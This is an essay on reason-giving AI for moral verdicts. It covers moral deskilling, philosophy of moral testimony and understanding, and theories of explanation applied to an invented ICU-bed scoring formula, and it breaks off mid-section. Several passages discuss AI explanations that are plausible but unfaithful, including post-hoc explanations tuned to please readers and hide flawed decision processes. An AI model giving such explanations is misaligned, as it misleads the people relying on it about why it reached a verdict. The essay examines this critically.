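# AI Systems That Give Reasons for Their Moral Verdicts

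## What is moral opacity, and why might giving reasons remedy it?

AI systems now make, or help make, decisions that depend on moral questions, such as who gets bail, who gets welfare, and which patient receives a donor organ. A verdict here means a system's output on what is right, permitted or deserved, or a decision that depends on such a judgement. Often neither the people who receive a verdict nor the officials who act on it can see its moral grounds, a condition called moral opacity. One proposed remedy is to build systems that give reasons for their verdicts, so that people can understand a verdict, check it, and keep their own ability to judge.

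### The court without opinions

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for an Australian National University research project under the philosopher Seth Lazar, illustrates the worry with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI replaces a high court and issues rulings without opinions. Lawyers would have only the record of outcomes to study, and their job would be to predict the next ruling. They would stop thinking through the reasons behind rulings, and Lazar and his colleagues expect that lawyers' skill in jurisprudence would drop sharply. They expect the same of moral skill, the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it well and act on the judgement.

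Lawyers today predict rulings largely by reading judges' explanations of earlier decisions. They can also use those explanations to argue that the earlier reasoning does not apply to the new facts, or that it was bad. A lawyer facing an AI that gave no reasons for its rulings could still predict that her client would probably lose, but she would have no stated reasoning to dispute.

The argument behind the example is that people tend to defer to automated systems, and AI systems tend to be inscrutable, giving reliable verdicts without showing the reasoning behind them. So people increasingly accept verdicts on morally loaded matters without learning the reasons for them. People who stop working with reasons get worse at it, and the result is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill (or the failure to acquire it) through lack of practice.

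That last step is an empirical claim, and the project set out to test it. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which lists the project under the same title, awarded it $233,680 for three years from July 2021. In one planned experiment, people would get a chance to cheat after a task in which they, a machine, or both had made the moral decisions. This would be a rather indirect test, since people can cheat and still judge very well whether cheating is wrong. Giving reasons answers only part of the argument about deskilling. The evidence on deskilling itself comes later.

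The Australian National University team proposes developing systems that can present reasons for their verdicts. This addresses inscrutability but not deference. People who are inclined to accept what a machine tells them may accept it just as readily when it gives reasons, without considering the reasons themselves.

Giving reasons also doesn't obviously help with a different argument in the same plan, which concerns lost practice. On this view, moral judgement is a kind of practical wisdom that people develop only by making decisions. A machine that decides for them therefore deprives them of practice, however well it explains its decisions, just as reading judicial opinions is no substitute for deciding cases. For this problem, the team instead suggests systems that hand a random sample of decisions back to human operators. They admit that the lost-practice argument is controversial, because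 people might be able to acquire skill in moral judgement purely intellectually. If so, reading good reasons could be a form of practice. The team claims only that reason-giving systems would be "potentially enhancing theoretical moral knowledge", which is less than skill.

The premise that AI systems do not show their working is also partly out of date. It still holds for a risk score or an unexplained refusal of credit, but a language model will give reasons for almost any verdict on request. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the explanations that such models give of their own answers are "plausible by default". Those explanations may or may not reflect the working that produced the answers.

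### An argument from character

Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, objects to opaque systems on separate grounds, which do not depend on anyone losing a skill. He argues from two premises:

1. Opaque AI suits users who do not care about understanding the decisions that affect their lives.
2. People who do not care about understanding those decisions do not realise their moral capacity.

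It follows that opaque AI suits people who do not realise their moral capacity, and is a bad fit for anyone who wants to.

Khalili draws his first premise from Hans Radder, a philosopher of technology, who holds that a technology works stably only where people behave in ways that let it work. An indifferent user does not disrupt it, but one who refuses to accept an output without reasons does when no reasons are available. The other premise rests on Shannon Vallor's virtue ethics, in which one virtue is a settled disposition to notice and understand what matters morally and to see how it fits into a larger whole. Khalili argues that someone with too little of this virtue cannot properly exercise justice, honesty or care either. In a talk whose abstract the University of Oslo published, Vallor warns that opaque decision systems can shrink "the space of moral reasons", on which people rely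 when they reflect, justify themselves and appeal to one another. Khalili adds that the characters of the people inside that space shrink with it.

He objects to opaque systems in decisions where understanding matters morally, such as hiring. He does not want to ban everything that people fail to understand. Hardly anyone knows how an LED screen works, and people drive cars they don't understand without moral loss. He also borrows a fictional case from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a dating system pairs up couples, sets an expiry date on each relationship, and answers every question about its choices by saying that everything happens for a reason.

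The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that opaque machines suit people who are indifferent to reasons to saying that they make people indifferent. The first can be true without the second, and an applicant who gets an unexplained refusal may well become more curious about the reasons. Khalili claims that opaque systems discourage people from developing their understanding, and he cites Michel Foucault on how artefacts form the people who live among them, but his argument is theoretical and he reports no measurements of users. He does consider the person affected by the decision, whom the court example leaves out. That person may have no professional skill to lose but still has an interest in knowing the reasons.

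### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds by who lacks an explanation. In "shallow" opacity, a bank could find out why its system refused a customer a credit card but does not tell the customer. In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either, because the system learned patterns that no programmer wrote down or can readily explain. In "deep" opacity, even the analysts' best efforts could not remove the problem. An institution can end shallow opacity by explaining its decision, but under standard opacity someone must first find the reasons or make them up.

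Moral opacity also differs from technical opacity. If engineers published every number inside the court AI, lawyers would still not know why the losing side deserved to lose. And if an AI judges that saving a drowning child comes before keeping a dinner date, people can see the grounds for that verdict without knowing how the system works.

The two often go together, though, and *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), a proposal for a reason-based design of AI agents, describes how. Developers commonly train an agent to follow a single policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that merges moral considerations with considerations of efficiency. Nobody can then recover the grounds of a decision, and the people it affects have no point at which they can challenge it. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make a similar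 complaint about reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They argue that such an agent can offer no real justification for its actions except that they maximised the reward.

Besides deskilling and character, legitimacy and responsibility are grounds for wanting reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people recognise an authority as rightful partly because it gives them reasons they can understand and evaluate, so opacity makes an authority less legitimate. Where nobody can explain each decision, it proposes substitutes such as published principles, short letters of reasons for weighty decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that a human who uses a system's recommendation to make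 a decision can properly answer for that decision only with an explanation of the recommendation. Their central case, in which the human and the system disagree, is well chosen, because an official who cannot see why the system disagrees with her can judge its recommendation by little except its track record.

A sceptic can object that demanding explanations from machines is a double standard, because humans are not much good at explaining themselves either. Müller concedes that human abilities here are "not too impressive", but replies that people ask one another for justification only to an extent, and ask for much more when the stakes are high, as they are in court. In any case, he wants the people who use an AI to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and does not expect the AI to explain its own reasoning.

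### Reasons, explanations and justifications

Philosophers distinguish at least two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or verdict, whether or not it moved anyone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will help to reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a government to impose it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent actually acted or judged. If ministers impose the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, their shareholding is their motivating reason, though the tax may still be a good one.

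Some philosophers add a further category for reasons that merely explain. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, her supposed infidelity motivates him, and nothing justifies the killing. This category is useful for machines because we can say what explains an output without settling whether a machine has motives.

Normative reasons can also matter even when they are outweighed. Knoks and Slavkovik use the familiar case of someone who must break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The promise still helps to explain why an apology seems due afterwards, but a bare verdict ("save the child") leaves it out.

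An explanation accounts for why something came about, while a justification shows that good normative reasons support a verdict. "The model counted your postcode heavily against you" might explain a refusal of credit, while "you could not repay this loan without hardship" would help justify it. Müller observes that a refused applicant who asks why wants a justification as well as a causal explanation.

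Computer scientists distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the output, while a plausible one convinces its readers, whether or not it is faithful. If a system rejected an application because of the postcode, an explanation that cites the postcode is faithful. "Your income is too low" would be unfaithful, but it may still convince the applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse these two qualities. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because she has no reason to doubt it.

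A post-hoc explanation comes after the verdict, from something other than the process that reached it. For example, developers can train a second program on human-written explanations and have it explain the first program's decision. Nothing guarantees that this explanation is faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Zachary Lipton's 2018 warning that developers can tune post-hoc explanations to please human readers and so hide a flawed decision process. A chain of thought, the text a language model writes as working before its final answer, is not post-hoc in this sense because it comes first, but it may still be unfaithful.

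### Four things a stated reason might do

People who call for reason-giving systems tend to want several things from them. A stated reason might show what produced the verdict, justify it, let a person check it, and teach that person to judge the next case. Knoks and Slavkovik report a similar list from the philosopher Daniel Whiting, in which reasons explain, justify and guide.

Suppose a system advises a judge to hold a defendant before trial, and gives as its reason that he committed two burglaries while on bail last year. If the burglaries drove the system's output, the stated reason shows what produced the verdict. If his postcode drove it, the stated reason is false as a report about the system, though it may be true of the defendant and may still justify holding him. Reporting that the postcode was decisive would accurately describe the system but would not justify holding him. *Benchmarking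 Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that makes this distinction. An explanation can give the correct argument for an answer even when the model reached that answer another way.

Helping people check an output is a separate function of giving reasons. The judge can pull the file and may find that the burglaries belong to another man with the same name. She has caught an error, whether or not the burglaries influenced the output. But if the burglaries are real and the output was actually based on the postcode, her check will find nothing wrong and the fault in the system will stay hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking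 ones accompany the right answers. Yet the highlights don't show how the system works or support its conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

Teaching requires the most of the reader. Suppose that next week the judge faces a defendant with one old burglary and a sick mother who depends on him. The reason she read this week has taught her something if it helps her weigh his case better. A reason can be faithful, sound and easy to check and still teach her nothing if she accepts it without thinking it through. That would be moral deference, which is adopting a moral view because someone else holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. A reason can also teach without being faithful. In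 one of Khalili's examples, a dating app advises a user to ask whether the couple have a realistic plan to grow together. The question may be worth asking even if the app's prediction never depended on it.

So a system may do one of these jobs well and another badly, and each job needs its own evidence. The following sections cover them in turn, beginning with moral understanding, which a reason would have to pass on in order to teach.

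## What is moral understanding, and can an explanation pass it on?

Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and judge new cases. People can know that an act is wrong without understanding why, just as a driver can learn from an engineer that a bridge is unsafe without learning the reason. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding adds to knowledge, and about whether one person can give understanding to another just by telling them. Most of them have had human advisors in mind, but their answers also bear on what a user could gain from reading a machine's reasons.

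### Taking someone's word for it

Suppose a man wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and believes her answer without looking into the question further. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses a case like this to raise the puzzle of why deferring on a moral question seems odd when it could give him knowledge. Nobody minds if he takes his friend's word on whether animals can suffer, or a physicist's word about physics. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that he himself defers to scientists whose track records he could not evaluate. But it seems that the man ought to make up his own mind about whether eating meat is wrong.

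The simplest explanation for unease about moral deference is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that anyone who believed this should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse to defer want to make the judgement themselves. A more plausible explanation is that moral experts are hard to find. Physicists hold posts at research institutions and publish in journals, but nobody accredits moral experts, and people disagree about a great deal of ethics. This surely explains some of the unease but not all of it, because the same disagreement ought to make people doubt their own moral judgement as much as a friend's. Howell also thinks that deference is, if anything, worse where almost nobody disagrees. An adult who relies on someone else's word that torturing people for fun is wrong is more worrying than one who defers about eating meat.

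Howell's best case against the "no experts" explanation is a man with amnesia who learns what his former self believed. If he finds out that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably trust his former self. But if he finds out that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems problematic for him to adopt the belief on that basis, even though he has no special reason to doubt his former self's honesty or competence.

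Howell is least troubled by moral deference when the advisor simply knows more of the relevant facts, such as how a vegetarian diet affects markets. He is more troubled when the advisor works out what a person's own values imply, as a priest might for someone who wants neither to lie to his parents nor to dishonour them. He is most troubled when the person takes the values themselves from the advisor.

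Sliwa (2012), in *In Defense of Moral Testimony*, doubts that there is anything wrong with moral deference itself. As Hills reports the argument, the stock examples are troubling for other reasons. Some involve people who are ignorant of basic moral truths, which is troubling however they remedy it. One of them phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child at the cost of his new suit. Other examples concern questions so controversial that nobody could expect to find a reliable advisor, and some people who ask for moral advice seem to be dodging responsibility.

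In some cases, deferring also looks clearly sensible. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones on Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but bad at spotting the subtler instances. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see their reasons. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain, 2024) makes a related argument that philosophers who write about marginalised people's experiences without sharing them should discuss such questions with the people concerned, and start by trusting them. Hills accepts that Sliwa's points explain part of the oddity and leaves open whether they explain the rest.

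### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills's own explanation is that deference can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, and that a virtuous person typically relies on understanding when she makes moral judgements. Let p be a moral claim, such as "eating meat is wrong", and let q be the reason why it is true, perhaps that farming causes too much suffering. Someone understands why p if she judges that p, judges that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can:

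1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from a similar reason, q′, that a similar claim, p′, is true, or probably true;
5. given p, supply q as the explanation;
6. given p′, supply q′ as the explanation.

The claim must also be true, since nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong if it isn't.

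The abilities that concern similar cases are the most demanding, because they go beyond anything the original explanation mentioned. They are also why Hills thinks testimony usually cannot pass on understanding. She compares moral understanding to know-how. It is quite hard to learn to swim or ride a bicycle by listening to an explanation, and she thinks people likewise acquire moral understanding by practising.

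Hills gives two reasons for caring about moral understanding. First, someone who understands why one act is wrong can make true judgements about other acts. Second, understanding lets people do the right thing for the right reason. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes the act right, so she denies that it has moral worth.

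Howell thinks this is too hasty. Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells it because lying is wrong, which seems a good reason. Howell is right that someone can learn a moral truth from another person without then acting on that person's say-so. But Sally still may not know why lying is wrong, and she could not know what to do when a lie would spare someone pain.

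Most of this debate concerns what Hills calls "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim made without reasons. A system that gives reasons offers more than that, but an example from Andreas Mogensen, which Boyd quotes in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, suggests that the problem can remain. Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and Danielle trusts her friend on both points. She can now recite a reason, but she depends on her friend's moral views as much as before. By Hills's list, Danielle can probably match this verdict with this reason, but she may still have no idea what to think about the next war. Someone who trusts a machine's verdict and reasons can end up in the same position.

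### Google Morals

Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers requests for directions. He stipulates that the app is reliable and that its users know this, which removes worries about error. Something still seems wrong with people who simply believe its answers.

Hills describes part of what they lack. A user who asks whether it is wrong to cause pain to non-rational animals and is told "yes" may have no idea what to say about animals that lack a concept of themselves. Howell's app gives only answers, and he does not discuss a version that explains them. But he describes people who have all the explanations anyone could want and still consult the app.

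Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it. He can explain what either side would say about almost any case, but he can't decide between them, so he asks the app which theory is true. It says utilitarianism is, and he concludes that he should harvest a healthy man's organs to save five other people. If the app is right, Sam knows what to do and can explain why as well as anyone. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether unnecessary pain is bad and works out the rest from there. Howell grants that both men have understanding in Hills's sense, but still finds them lacking.

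Ursula, by contrast, reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it, but she is poor at giving reasons and at following sophisticated ones, and leaves that to others. She lacks most of the abilities on Hills's list, yet Howell finds her admirable in a way that Sam and Urkel may not be.

Howell argues that a virtue joins beliefs, feelings and motives in one settled disposition, whereas a belief that rests on someone else's word is largely cut off from the rest of a person's character. Explanations would partly fix this, because someone who knows why an act is wrong can justify her view to others, apply it to new cases, teach it to her children, and notice when it conflicts with her other beliefs. But they would not guarantee that she cares. Howell's comparison is a listener who accepts on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and remains indifferent to it. He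 allows that the listener would be much more likely to come to appreciate it if he had learned this by studying the history of opera. Long engagement with reasons might therefore do more for a person's feelings than a one-line explanation.

Hills replies that other ways of reaching a moral belief carry the same risk. A person can "just see" that it is right to help the needy and not care very much, and a belief taken from a friend can fit in well with everything else a person thinks. Deferring to the friend might even be a first step towards virtue. Howell holds that a belief is not integrated while deference sustains it. He doubts that a belief still rests on anyone's say-so once it fits in with the person's intuitions, motives and other values. So he could agree that deference can be a first step, provided the person moves beyond it.

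Howell now treats the app as more than a thought experiment. In *‘A natural fit’*, Rice University's profile of him, he worries that people who use AI for things that require deep thought may be giving up "an important project of self-construction and development".

### Can one person simply tell another?

Howell also questions whether understanding why an act is wrong differs from knowing why it is wrong. If it doesn't, people can get this understanding from testimony, like other knowledge. Hills answers that knowing why may require fewer abilities than understanding why.

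In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) rejects the separation. She holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. Boyd illustrates Sliwa's view with Mary, who understands why eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor, who merely knows that it is. On this view, Mary knows some crucial reasons that Eleanor doesn't, and if Mary tells her those reasons, Eleanor will understand too.

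Danielle is a problem for this simple and attractive picture of what an explanation does, because she also heard the reasons. Boyd tries to explain the difference between Eleanor and Danielle. He argues that no testimony works by deference alone, since a listener always needs some concepts and beliefs of her own to understand what she hears. He calls testimony "cooperative" when it relies much more on those beliefs.

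In one of his examples, a girl named Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it would hurt her, but she has not thought about her brother's pain, and she hits him. Their mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister, and Sarah can fit the new claim into reasons she already understands. In another example, Sascha believes that eating intelligent creatures is wrong, and orders cuttlefish. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart.

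According to Boyd, a speaker's testimony that p because q gives a listener understanding when the listener already grasps the reasons for a closely related claim and considers the speaker trustworthy. Danielle doesn't meet this condition if she brings almost nothing of her own to what her friend tells her about the war. Boyd also thinks Sarah can't understand from testimony alone why she shouldn't lie to her brother, because her reasons for not hitting her sister are too far removed from lying.

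One objection is that Audrey only supplies a fact about cuttlefish, and Sascha does the moral thinking himself. Boyd replies that Audrey also tells Sascha he shouldn't eat them, which is a moral claim, and that she deliberately relies on what he already believes. That is true, but Sascha had the moral principle before she spoke. In both examples the listener was already close to understanding. Cooperative testimony may be common and useful, but it will help least with people like Peter, who have trouble seeing the reasons.

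### Seeing what follows

In *The Object of Moral Understanding* (*Ergo*, 2024), Dishaw argues that moral understanding includes understanding how a consideration bears on what to do, as well as understanding why a moral claim is true. He thinks everyone in this debate has considered only the second part.

His main example is a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise the price. The manager knows this would be wrong and can explain why, but he doesn't count its wrongness as a reason against it, and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money. Dishaw notes that this man could correctly judge a wide range of slightly different cases and explain each one, so he would have the abilities on Hills's list.

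Dishaw argues that the manager's failing is a mistake in his thinking, against the objection that he understands and just has bad motives. In Dishaw's variation, the manager concludes that he should not raise the price and then gives in to temptation, so his only failing is motivational. The original manager never reaches that conclusion. The distinction seems right, though it depends on the claim that wrongness gives everyone a reason to act, which the manager denies.

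Dishaw also describes people who can't explain the right verdict because they have reached the wrong one. Anna, a journalist about to travel to a war zone, has to choose between lying to her parents and leaving them sick with worry. She decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is a mistake. She can't understand why lying is right, since it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe it is. But she has seen what matters in her situation and given weight to both sides, which Dishaw counts as partial moral understanding. This requires a true consideration that the person is aware of, sees as important, and is disposed to use well when she deliberates. She doesn't need a theory of why it matters. For example, people can understand how a promise bears on what they should do without knowing why promises bind.

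### When deferring is required

None of this shows that people should refuse to defer. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that deference can be required when the risk of wronging others is high. If an advisor is more likely than the person asking to know whether an act would wrong someone, ignoring the advice raises the risk that someone gets hurt, and wanting to work things out for oneself is a poor excuse for that. According to Boyd, Enoch also holds that people who don't know what to do can act with moral worth when they follow advice, because asking for it was the best thing they could do.

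His opponents concede much of this. Howell says that someone who can't find out the moral truth without substantial burden should perhaps almost always defer, and that the fault lies in the person, not the act. Hills compares people who lack moral understanding to people who lack temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but some people would do better not to try, and some would likewise do better to find a good advisor and do as they are told. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants Hills that testimony yields at best knowledge, but doubts that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony, since they can accept a verdict now and work out the reasons later.

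Enoch's argument applies only if the advisor is more reliable than the user, but it applies equally well whether or not the advisor gives reasons. It supports relying on good verdicts but doesn't explain how anyone comes to understand them.

### An altered case

Suppose Dana has written a novel and asks her friend Tom whether it is good enough for her to make a living as a writer. Tom thinks it is poor but plans to tell her it is wonderful. He asks an AI advisor, which replies that he should not lie to her, because she is about to quit her job based on his answer and the lie would take away her chance to decide knowing the facts.

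Tom now has a verdict and a reason, and he can repeat the reason. That doesn't show that he understands it, because he could repeat it just by remembering the advisor's sentence.

A second case, altered so that the sentence no longer fits, would be more revealing. Tom's brother wants to buy a used car from one of Tom's colleagues and asks whether the colleague looks after it. Tom knows that the gearbox is failing. He could truthfully reply that his colleague washes the car every week. This case has no novel and no lie in it, but Tom's brother would be relying on the answer to make an expensive decision, and it would mislead him. If Tom understands the advice about Dana, he should be able to do the following without going back to the advisor:

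1. Notice that his brother is relying on him, although nobody has pointed it out.
2. Conclude that the misleading answer would be wrong, or probably wrong.
3. Explain why in his own words, without appealing to the advisor's authority.
4. Supply the same explanation if someone else gives him the verdict first.
5. Recognise changes that would remove the reason, such as his brother already knowing about the gearbox.
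6. Count the reason against the misleading answer when he decides what to say.

Hills's list covers the conclusion and the explanations, but it starts from information the person already has. The relevant feature is seldom marked in real cases, so Tom also has to notice it. Dishaw requires that he count the reason when he decides. Checking whether someone recognises when the reason no longer applies helps to identify people who have learned only a slogan. If Tom later refuses to fib to Dana about her own surprise party because the advisor told him not to lie to her, he has probably learned a rule about Dana without understanding the reason for it.

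Sliwa could accept much of this test too, since someone with the ability to know right from wrong should be able to use it in new cases. But a single score would hide the difference between Ursula, who would treat the brother well but explain herself badly, and the hedge fund manager, who could give a flawless explanation and still mislead him. It makes sense to score verdicts, explanations and conduct separately, and to use several cases, because a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time.

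### What a machine's explanation would need

All of these accounts allow that a machine's explanation can help produce understanding, but they set different conditions. Sliwa's condition is the easiest to meet. The explanation has to contain true reasons that the user lacks, and the user has to come to know them by reading it. That rules out a fluent system that is right only by luck. Her emphasis on experience may also limit what an explanation can pass on, since someone whose friend has deceived him may know things about deception that are hard to get from a paragraph.

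Boyd's condition depends much more on the reader. Tom must already grasp a closely related case and regard the advisor as trustworthy. The same explanation could therefore give one user understanding and another only an isolated fact. A system designed with this in mind would try to find out what the user already accepts and build on it. Boyd also assumes that the speaker has worked out what is true, which leaves open whether a machine can vouch for its reasons in that way.

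In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai offer a way to avoid this question by distinguishing learning by deference from learning by what they call inspiration. Sonja relies on Rahij's word if he tells her that it is raining, but she sees for herself if he points at the window. Inspiration can work even when the speaker does not mean what he says. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her new paper, and one day the joke prompts her to find a real mistake. An AI system could likewise prompt a user to see a moral truth without itself believing or knowing anything, provided that she treats its output as something to think about and makes the connection herself.

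This fits well with Hills. On her account, the advisor's explanation can give Tom something to practise on, and he acquires understanding by exercising the abilities on many cases. A single explanation would be enough only if he already had most of the abilities.

How a system could get users to take this attitude is less clear. Landes and colleagues favour advisors that ask questions, but they point out that a question like "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, and that a flat assertion can start someone thinking. Their approach also requires users to respect the system enough to consider what it says, but not so much that they simply obey. Experiments can test whether real users weigh the reasons they read.

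On Dishaw's view, the advisor would have to get Tom to see Dana's reliance on him as important and to give it proper weight when he decides. The advisor could do that and still be wrong about what Tom should do. If it set out the right considerations but misjudged the balance between them, Tom might end up like Anna, with a mistaken verdict but a better grasp of what was at stake. Howell would add that Tom could learn to handle these considerations correctly and still feel little about deceiving his friend.

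## What does the philosophy of explanation say about explaining a model?

Philosophers developed most of their theories of explanation with natural science in mind, for questions such as why a gas expands or a bridge falls down. The theories also apply to a model's verdicts, and they differ on what an explanation should provide. An invented case, simple enough to work through by hand, shows how they differ.

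A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Its software gives the bed to the patient with the higher score, where

score = 0.6 × survival chance + 0.4 × (life-years gained ÷ 40).

Patient A has a survival chance of 0.8 and stands to gain 10 years of life. Patient B has a survival chance of 0.6 and stands to gain 30 years.

| Patient | Survival part | Life-years part | Score |
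|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 10/40 = 0.10 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 30/40 = 0.30 | 0.66 |

So B gets the bed. Whether life-years ought to count at all is a moral question for the next section.

### Deriving the verdict from a rule

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and facts about the situation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) gives the example of an oar that looks bent to someone in a rowboat. The laws of refraction, together with the facts that the oar is straight and partly under water, entail that it will look bent.

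In the hospital case, the general premises are the formula and the rule that the higher score wins, and the particular facts are the four numbers about the patients. Together they imply that B gets the bed. From this derivation, A's family can see that the verdict came from a policy that applies to everyone, and they can check the arithmetic. The rule also determines what would happen to patients who have not arrived yet, so it does more than describe past cases, although it isn't a law of nature because the hospital could change it.

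The standard objection is that deductions can run backwards, from a result to the facts that explain it. The formula adds 0.01 to the score for each life-year, so anyone who knows B's score and survival chance can deduce that B stands to gain (0.66 − 0.36) ÷ 0.01 = 30 years. The deduction is sound and uses the same rule, but B's score doesn't explain B's life expectancy. Philosophers usually make this point with a flagpole, whose height one can deduce from the length of its shadow.

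Hempel later allowed statistical laws too, if they made the event highly probable. Suppose the hospital held a lottery weighted by score. B would win with a probability of 0.66 ÷ 1.24, or about 53%. On Hempel's view nobody could explain B's win, because it was only slightly more likely than not. Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability and asked which facts affect the event's probability. On his view the scores help to explain the result whoever wins.

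### Causes and contrasts

James Woodward's theory of causal explanation avoids the problem of backward deductions. Vaassen (2022) applies it to algorithms in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*. On this account, X causally explains Y if, when X is changed and Y's other causes are held fixed, Y or its probability also changes. Giving A more life-years would raise his score, but writing a higher score into his record would not lengthen his life, so his life-years explain his score and not the reverse.

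A is 0.08 behind, so he would have won the bed with more than 18 life-years or with a survival chance above about 0.93. An intervention on the policy could also have changed the result, since A would have won if the hospital had put a weight of more than about 0.71 on survival and the rest on life-years. All of this follows from the formula, but a family who received only the derivation would have to work it out themselves.

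Vaassen values such explanations because they let people plan. An applicant who learns that he was rejected for weak references can get better ones. Patient A can't do much about his life expectancy, but his doctors can check the estimate. If the figure of 10 years came from a mistaken diagnosis, correcting it to 20 would have got him the bed, but correcting it to 15 would not.

Some AI tools look for the smallest change that would flip a verdict, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. It isn't obvious which change is smallest here. A needs either eight more years or a survival chance 0.13 higher. These can only be compared by their effect on the score, and each raises it by 0.08.

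The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else, and that a good answer cites a relevant difference between the two. For example, B leads A by 0.08 because B is 0.20 ahead on life-years but 0.12 behind on survival.

A third patient, C, has a survival chance of 0.5 and 30 life-years, and scores 0.60. B still gets the bed, but B outscores C only because B is more likely to survive, since their life-years are equal. "B had more years to gain" is therefore a fair answer to A's family but would be false if given to C's family, even though both are asking about the same verdict.

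Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, complains that AI researchers confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactuals. A contrastive explanation can cite B's leads and deficits, which are facts about actual patients, while the threshold of 18 years is a counterfactual about a situation that never arose. A family may want both, but providing one doesn't automatically provide the other.

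### Mechanisms and questions

Other philosophers think that an explanation should show how the parts of a system produce the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Suppose that, in the hospital, a nurse enters test results, one program estimates survival from them, another looks up life expectancy in a table, and a third combines the two numbers and ranks the patients. The formula does not show these parts or how they are organised, and a clerk could have produced the same scores by hand.

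Knowing the mechanism helps most when something goes wrong. If the life-expectancy table were ten years out of date, the derivation would still be valid and A would still have needed more than 18 life-years on the record. But a technician who knew the parts would know where to look for the error. Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. Someone can treat the survival program as a single part or ask how it works, just as a biologist can treat a firing neuron as one event or study the ion channels inside it.

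Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a question, so the right explanation depends on who is asking. In his analysis, a why-question has a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic here is that B got the bed. The contrast class contains the alternatives the questioner has in mind, and the relevance relation specifies what kind of answer she wants. A's daughter wants to know why the bed went to B instead of her father. An administrator might ask why the hospital gave the bed to anyone instead of keeping it free for emergencies, and the scores don't answer that question.

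Páez thinks pragmatic theories like this lack objectivity. If the questioner alone decides what is relevant, the patients' star signs could apparently count as an explanation for a family who believe in astrology. It seems possible to accept part of van Fraassen's view without accepting this result. The family can choose their question, but if they ask what caused the verdict, star signs are a wrong answer, because changing A's star sign would not change his score.

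### When a network computes the score

Suppose the hospital trains a large neural network on the records of past patients and uses it in place of the formula. The network takes several hundred readings from each patient and outputs one score. It scores A at 0.58 and B at 0.66, as before.

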